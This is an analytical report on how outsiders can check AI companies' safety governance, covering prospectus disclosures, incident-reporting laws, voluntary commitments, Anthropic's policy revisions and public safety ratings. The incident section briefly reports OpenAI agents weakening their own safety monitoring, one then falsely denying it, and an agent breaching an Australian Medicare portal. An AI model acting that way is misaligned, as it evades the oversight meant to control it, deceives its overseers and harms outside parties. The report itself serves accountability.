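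Securities law is about money rather than safety, but it can force a company to explain who controls it. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus. The company must describe the voting rights of each class of share, its directors and executives, its largest shareholders, important legal proceedings and the main risks to the business. Anthropic's complicated share structure became clear through this kind of disclosure.

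Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a two-paragraph announcement, the company said that it had not set the price or the number of shares, that the sale would depend on market conditions, and that the notice was not an offer to sell anything. It published the notice under Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives only a few basic facts. A longer notice might have broken the limits on promoting shares at this stage.

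Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important or is misleading because of an omission, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The legal protection that listed companies normally have for forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering. Lawyers therefore write the prospectus cautiously, preferring "may" to "will" and listing almost anything that could go wrong.

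A warning that a model could cause serious harm is weak evidence that the company expects it to, because nearly every AI company would include one. Specific statements about the present or the past are much stronger evidence, because investors could sue if the statements were false.

In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Investors thus learned from the filing the result of an internal risk decision and the company's reason for it, but not who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed.

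A prospectus is also useful because the company writing it wants to have warned investors about every problem they might later sue over, whereas in a blog post about safety it wants to look careful. If the prospectus describes a safeguard as less reliable than the blog post does, the prospectus is probably closer to what the company's lawyers think they can defend. OpenAI hasn't yet published a prospectus, so outsiders can't make this comparison for it.

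### Which incidents companies have to report

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It can be theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that results in death or injury. It can also be harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires an incident on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, when this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

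An AI agent could therefore break into another organisation's computers without the company having to report it, if nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Under the EU Code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes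 one excuse for not reporting.

The public has learned about incidents mainly from what companies chose to publish and from governments and journalists. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of which happened in May or June. None of the state laws requires a company to publish individual incidents. OpenAI chose which cases to describe, and the total doesn't show how many it left out.

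Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases come close to SB 53's category for deceptive models, but the law covered them only if they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the company is the first to judge. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. Any report it made to California about the cases is confidential.

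An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These dates don't establish how long OpenAI itself had known.

On those facts, SB 53 probably didn't require a report to anyone. The EU Code might have, if the breach counted as serious, but the report would have gone to European officials. None of the four sets of rules gives a foreign government the right to be told that a company's agent has entered its systems. Under OpenAI's own framework, staff check after an incident which reports the law requires and whether any other "external outreach is advisable". As far as these rules were concerned, telling Australia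 promptly would have been a matter of judgement for OpenAI.

### Investigations and enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand information about an incident before a company decides that it is reportable. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and also sent demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

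The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. This lets it compare what a company told customers about a safeguard with what its staff wrote about it internally, which no outside researcher can do. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it leaves enforcement to California's attorney general.

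The FTC's demands are not a finding that either company broke the law. The documents go to the FTC, so the public may see little of them unless the agency brings a case or publishes a settlement.

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have been publicly penalized under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models. New York's law had not taken effect, and Illinois's framework and audit duties were more than a year away. The Commission could act only from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From that date it could request information, demand access to models or order a recall.

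The lack of penalties so far is weak evidence that companies are complying, because California's law is less than a year old and the Commission has held its powers for only four months. Regulators also need staff who can understand what companies send them. When the Code came out in 2025, its lead drafters supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and asked for much higher pay for technical experts. They worried that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow frontier AI developments.

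## What makes a company's commitment checkable

A commitment is a statement that a named company will or won't do something in the future. Most of what frontier AI companies promise goes beyond what the law requires. Outsiders can check some commitments using only the date and public web pages, but even access to the company's offices wouldn't let them check a commitment whose wording doesn't settle what would count as keeping it.

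### How binding a promise is

Aspirations are the least binding kind of commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He may well mean it, but the only trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, which nobody else can observe.

An internal policy is a little stronger, because it gives staff instructions and they can be disciplined for ignoring them. A public pledge adds the risk of embarrassment. A contract lets the other party sue if the company breaks it, and a legal duty lets the state punish violations.

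Companies partly control where a promise sits in this order. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but the developer decides much of what that framework contains. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's separate compliance document is weaker than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

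A binding promise can also be harder to check than a voluntary one. The public can seldom read a company's contracts, and California keeps developers' summaries of internal risks confidential. But anyone can see whether a company has published a document it promised to publish.

### Seven questions

The following test measures how much of a commitment an outsider has to take on trust.

1. **Who must act?** The answer should be a company or a post within it. If a promise belongs to "the industry", no particular company can break it.
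2. **What must they do?** A critic and a supporter of the company should be able to agree on whether it did this.
3. **What triggers it?** Some promises apply at once, and others only after an event such as a test result. A company that alone judges whether the event has happened can avoid the promise without breaking it.
4. **By when?** A promise without a date can't be late.
5. **Could an outsider see whether it happened?** The best evidence comes from somewhere the company doesn't control.
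6. **Who can change the text, and with what notice?** A company that can rewrite a promise overnight has promised very little about next year.
7. **What follows a breach?** The answer might be a fine, a lawsuit, a public report or nothing.

The table applies the test to five well-known commitments.

| Question | OpenAI's 20% pledge (2023) | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | Paris Call (2026) | Anthropic's delay and wait (2026) |
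|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | OpenAI | Each signatory | Each signatory | Developers, often jointly with governments and researchers | Anthropic |
| What must they do? | Spend 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 on aligning superintelligence | Keep eight broad promises on safety, security and public trust | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks they can't keep within limits | Disclose risks, support outside tests, be able to shut models down | Start training the next model at least six weeks late; keep new frontier models out of capabilities research for 14 days |
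| What triggers it? | Nothing; it applied at once | A model more powerful than the existing frontier, or than the company's own best | For holding back a model, risk limits that each company sets | Often unclear | Nothing for the delay; a newly trained frontier model for the wait |
| By when? | July 2027 | No general date | February 2025 for the framework | No date | January 2027 at the earliest for training; 14 days for the wait |
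| Could an outsider see? | No | In part | Yes for the framework, rarely for the rest | In part | Not without inside access |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI, without notice | Unclear | Each company can rewrite its own framework | Unclear | Anthropic, without notice |
| What follows a breach? | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty |

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

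In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to aligning superintelligence. Despite the specific figure, the pledge was hard to check because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had secured. The wording also set no schedule within the four years, so OpenAI could use a quarter of the pledged amount each year or leave nearly all of it until the last year.

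Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to its share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team around the same time.

This is good evidence that OpenAI did not treat the pledge as a budget. It doesn't prove a breach, because the four years run until July 2027. The pledge had also changed by August 2024, when Sam Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That version has no end date, and safety efforts could include ordinary product filters. OpenAI could keep the second promise while breaking the first, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had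 kept either.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed on in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous capabilities to supporting work on society's greatest challenges.

The first group of signatories made promises about models more powerful than the best in the industry, while the second group's promises covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Read literally, the first group's promises would not apply to a company's most capable model ever if a competitor already had a better one, so the company could release it without meeting them.

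Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They found this material by hand and with an AI search tool. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements. The whole team discussed the rest.

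The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Some commitments also had much higher average scores than others:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Falls to 84% without companies that make no such models |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

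(The paper also gives 22.9% for the last of these, but 17% fits the individual scores it describes.)

One indicator related to governance teams covered the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety staff. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements giving a federal institute access to their models.

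A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its commitment, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well and have sensible reasons not to disclose how. But at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

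The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had not defined what protecting children required.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, even though both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a high score may partly reflect a company's willingness to promise what it was doing anyway. The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and what they would not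 have done without it.

### Seoul and a late model card

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. Ten months after the deadline, then, the other eight signatories had no framework that METR recognised. Outsiders can check this without the companies' help, which is unusual for a voluntary promise.

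In the more important Seoul promise, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set limits. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a framework that set conditions for halting only one of the two.

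Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new public releases, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. When TechCrunch asked why, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, replied that the company considered the release "experimental". Doshi said that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a card when it became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller report later.

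In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments over the episode. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined the model.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on whether an experimental version counts as a "release". Google can reasonably argue that it doesn't, since companies do use limited trials to find problems before a full launch. But members of the public could use the model, and were exposed to any risks it posed, for 22 days before they could read about them. A promise to publish the model card on the first day that anyone outside the company can use a model would have avoided this ambiguity.

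### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting at which governments and AI companies agreed on a declaration about the safety of advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

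Even establishing who signed what can be difficult. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the statement is open to more signatures. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the Canadian copy. The difference may be a clerical error, but readers have no change log to check.

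Developers promise in the text to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. These promises are useful because they name an action, and the shutdown promise covers models the public never sees. The promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, since it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.

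Developers promise only to be "working on" a clear internal governance structure that assigns responsibilities, provides enough resources and includes independent oversight. A company could keep that promise for years without finishing the structure.

The signatories also agreed to create a public repository of evaluation material and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. An outsider could check whether the repository exists, but not whether it is late, because the commitment has no deadline. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. It is too early to judge whether the companies are keeping them.

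### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

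Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

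The best public evidence for the delay is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which predates the announcement. According to the same post, Anthropic told investors there that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in the prospectus could have led to lawsuits, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. But readers can't check the dates from the prospectus. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month before it made headlines.

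Someone with inside access could check much more. Computer logs would show when pretraining began and whether researchers used a new model during its first 14 days. Dated plans would show whether a November start had been realistic. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have employee-like access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that these evaluators haven't received everything the term "embedded evaluators" implies.

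The pause on general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco reported the same day, is easier to check because customers would notice if it ended. But Anthropic decides which models count as new frontier models.

All these steps are voluntary, though Amodei hopes to "formalize" them over time. Doing so would address a complaint from Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, about an earlier round of slowdowns in September. He asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions (Fortune, 2026). For now, Anthropic could shorten the 14-day wait without telling anyone.

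### When a company rewrites its promise

Companies expect to revise their safety frameworks, and all twelve that METR compared include provisions for updates. The useful details are who has to agree to a change and how much warning outsiders get.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. But Anthropic keeps a change log and leaves old versions online, so outsiders can see afterwards what changed.

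Version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to be the latest. The table's final column is a judgement about whether each version requires more or less of the company.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability; tests every three months | Starting point |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months; clarified several ambiguous rules | Looser on timing |
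| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the threshold for automated AI research in two | Stricter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must stop | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to meet safety standards regardless of competitors; added risk reports and a roadmap of goals | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
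| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for reports on single models | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Probably changed the rules on redactions and on the dates that risk reports cover | Unclear |

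The entry for version 3.4 is an inference. Anthropic lists those changes in its August risk report but not in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made by far the largest change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

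An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that these conditions will seldom hold.

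Anthropic's roadmap goals are more specific but less binding, since the company calls them public goals that it will grade itself on. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method of getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, and still includes the original wording. The goal does well on the first four questions of the test, but Anthropic itself judged whether its work met the goal.

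In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had treated it as one of four categories of severe risk since 2023. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 also covers harmful manipulation, which restores part of what the company had voluntarily removed, probably because the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to consider that risk.

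### Learning, or emptying the promise

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by arguing that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. If a company discovers that a promise makes the world less safe, it should change the promise.

Some rules also didn't work in practice. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, partly because it was improving them. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The policy's first version also required a safety margin that the company couldn't reliably calculate. Nobody had run a policy like this before, so some early rules were bound to be wrong. A company that could never revise its rules would probably write vaguer ones.

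Critics can cite the same history as evidence that Anthropic loosens its commitments when they are about to become difficult to keep, which would make them worth very little. Anthropic missed a three-month deadline by three days and then doubled the interval. It narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. On 10 February 2026 it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set requirements for models past that threshold. Calvin lists the new policy, version 3.0, among his reasons for doubting the company, because it no longer includes unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

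Amodei replied to Calvin by listing choices that went against Anthropic's commercial interests, including delaying the release of the Mythos model and supporting SB 53. According to techtrenches.dev, he wrote in October that the Mythos delay, from February to June, had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead. These choices are evidence that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. They don't resolve the complaint about promises, because a company that acts well at its own discretion can stop whenever it wants.

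Evidence about timing would help decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic's staff had argued for the changes long before a threshold came close, learning would be the better explanation. If the first drafts appeared after staff realised that the company couldn't meet a requirement, the critics would have the better case. The public record includes the dates of the final versions but not of the drafts. An outside reviewer with access to the drafts and their dates could settle much of the dispute.

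The direction of a company's rule changes also helps show why it made them. If it changes its rules only because it is learning, it should sometimes find that they were too weak. Anthropic has tightened some rules, mostly on disclosure and review, but its largest change loosened its duty to act. This pattern fits a company that has learned a good deal about procedure and has also given up its most demanding promise. Version 3.0 therefore made it easier to check Anthropic's reasoning, but harder to predict what the company will do.

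Anthropic's next risk report, which should appear by the end of February 2027, will be a small test. The company told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under version 3.4, it needs a published outside review if a risk report covers models past that threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic based its finding on models it expects to build, so it could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold. Doing so to avoid a review would support the critics.

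A harder test would come if Congress or an agreement between companies bound every frontier developer to the same safety standards, because Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its unilateral promise would no longer apply. If that reason was sincere, the company should make the old promise again, with a date, a named official and a penalty.

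## Ratings compiled from public documents

Several organisations check the commitments of many companies at once and score the results. They rely mostly on public documents, so they learn little more about a governance team than a patient reader could.

### How a rating is built

The most detailed recent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, and sorted them into six domains. They then chose nine companies, mainly by how capable their models were. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

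Staff collected evidence until 3 June from system cards, safety frameworks, news reports and other public material. They also sent the companies a questionnaire to fill gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

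The choice of indicators probably affects the result most, because a company gets no credit for a practice that no indicator covers. Domain weights matter less in this index. Anthropic has the highest or joint-highest letter grade in all six domains, so almost any weighting would leave it first.

A company's rating can also depend on whether it answers survey questions. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in survey answers and scored 5.6 out of 10 for its quality. Anthropic, which publishes its policy, scored 5.7.

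### The AI Safety Index

The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the three domains most relevant to governance teams. The numeric scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | C | B- |
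| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The governance grade is mostly about whistleblowing, which three of its four indicators cover: how much of the whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers legal structure. None covers who can stop a launch, which falls under risk governance, one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain. The institute doesn't publish separate grades for risk governance or policy engagement.

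In their comments, the experts objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executive leadership. They also found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions.

For policy engagement, the institute listed each company's position on laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, but sometimes used a trade association's position instead. For Google and Meta on SB 315, for example, it recorded only that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, opposed the bill. A company may disagree with its trade association, but it can also let the association oppose a bill that it doesn't want to oppose in its own name.

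Some of the evidence was inconsistent or old. The experts' grading sheet listed "No public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53, yet quoted OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, but in the published findings the experts criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill. The entry on Anthropic's legal structure repeated text from summer 2025 and left out that in April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews.

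The institute publishes the companies' survey answers, which also revealed new information. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the model was broadly used inside the company. It also said it had no written rule requiring it to notify an outside body if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Meta described a planned channel for staff to report catastrophic risks to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, among others.

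One question was about the names and sizes of technical safety teams. OpenAI listed Preparedness among its teams but gave no headcounts. This was a few months before the dispute over whether the Preparedness team still existed. Z.ai reported a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

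The researchers asked companies to submit transparency reports. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered the information themselves, with AI agents helping to search and people reviewing what the agents found. The researchers also discussed the companies' practices with them.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

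Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The team changed the indicators and made several harder to meet, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training.

This index measures little about governance teams themselves. It covers some of what they produce, such as usage policies and risk evaluations, but not their lobbying. IBM's score shows that it is unusually open about its models, but not whether it has staff with the power to stop a release.

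### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates the commitments in companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work there, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include who is responsible for a risk and whether anyone independent oversees the work, so they come closer to measuring decision rights than the Future of Life Institute's governance grade does.

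In 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores are more useful for understanding its method than for judging the companies today.

AI Lab Watch was an earlier project by Zach Stein-Perlman. Its July 2025 scorecard gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1% (AI Lab Watch, 2025). The seven weighted categories included risk assessment and support for safety research, but not internal governance or policy engagement. Stein-Perlman wrote about companies' policy advocacy separately. In the latest newsletter listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, from September 2025, he argued that all the US frontier companies opposed strong regulation to varying degrees.

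The project seems to have stopped around 15 September 2025, the date the Future of Life Institute gives for the website's last update. The institute still uses the site's list of safety research and adds newer papers itself.

### Google DeepMind in four ratings

Google DeepMind's position varies more than that of most companies.

| Rating | Google DeepMind's result | What the rating mainly measures |
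|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, 2026 | Third of nine | Practices in six domains, as judged by a panel |
| SaferAI, 2025 | 20%, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Commitments in safety frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Second of seven | Technical safety work and planning |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | In the middle group of 13 (scored as Google) | Disclosure about models |

AI Lab Watch based 14% of each company's overall score on boosting safety research, a category in which Google DeepMind scored 56% and OpenAI 37%. Without that category, Google DeepMind's overall lead over OpenAI would shrink from about four percentage points to about one. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a low score despite the company's good safety research, because the company's policies contained few firm commitments.

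The AI Safety Index's expert panel gave Google DeepMind some credit for research and commitments, but called it "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between chief executive Demis Hassabis's public warnings and Google's political conduct. Those comments and the company's C- for governance are more informative about its governance staff than its third place overall.

### Objections to the ratings

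Ratings may reward a company for a good policy that it ignores in practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Meta, for example, scored 4.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, not far behind the leaders, while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The experts took this into account, which they could do only because the case was public, and gave Meta a D+ for governance.

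As in the White House commitments study, a company may also score zero for a practice it has, because the raters found no evidence of it. When the institute scored whistleblowing policies, it gave zero wherever it found no information. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but the policy isn't public and the company scored 0.5. All nine companies got zero for rules on how long to keep reports, although some probably have such rules.

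*Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what companies disclose after they release a model, warns against treating a low score as evidence of misconduct. Raters can fairly reply that a company can correct a mistaken zero by publishing the policy or answering the survey, though this is harder for security measures.

Reputation may also influence the grades, because the experts know which company they are judging. One called Alibaba Cloud's results on safety benchmarks "stronger than expected", which suggests the experts had expectations but could revise them. Narrow criteria like SaferAI's leave less room for reputation than a single letter grade for a whole domain. A rater could test for this bias by giving some graders extracts with the company names removed, but none of the four raters appears to have published such a test.

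Raters also have policy aims. When the previous AI Safety Index was released in December 2025, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and that they lobbied against binding standards, according to The American Bazaar. The index has ten information-sharing indicators. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey and on another for endorsing its statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These two indicators probably have little effect on the grades. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both got a D for information sharing.

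The choice of experts is a more serious concern. One of the seven is Sneha Revanur, founder and president of Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed and the institute has helped to fund. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. This doesn't show that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It does publish the evidence, so readers can grade the companies themselves.

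Stanford's team handled a similar problem more openly. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and explains that the scores were already final and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Companies can tailor their disclosures to the indicators. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the research team, so the scores partly measure that effort. They suspect that the largest companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for the top. Tailoring disclosures does no harm when an indicator covers useful information, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It is a bigger problem for whistleblowing, because a company can quickly add a sentence forbidding retaliation.

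### Agreement between raters, and companies' responses

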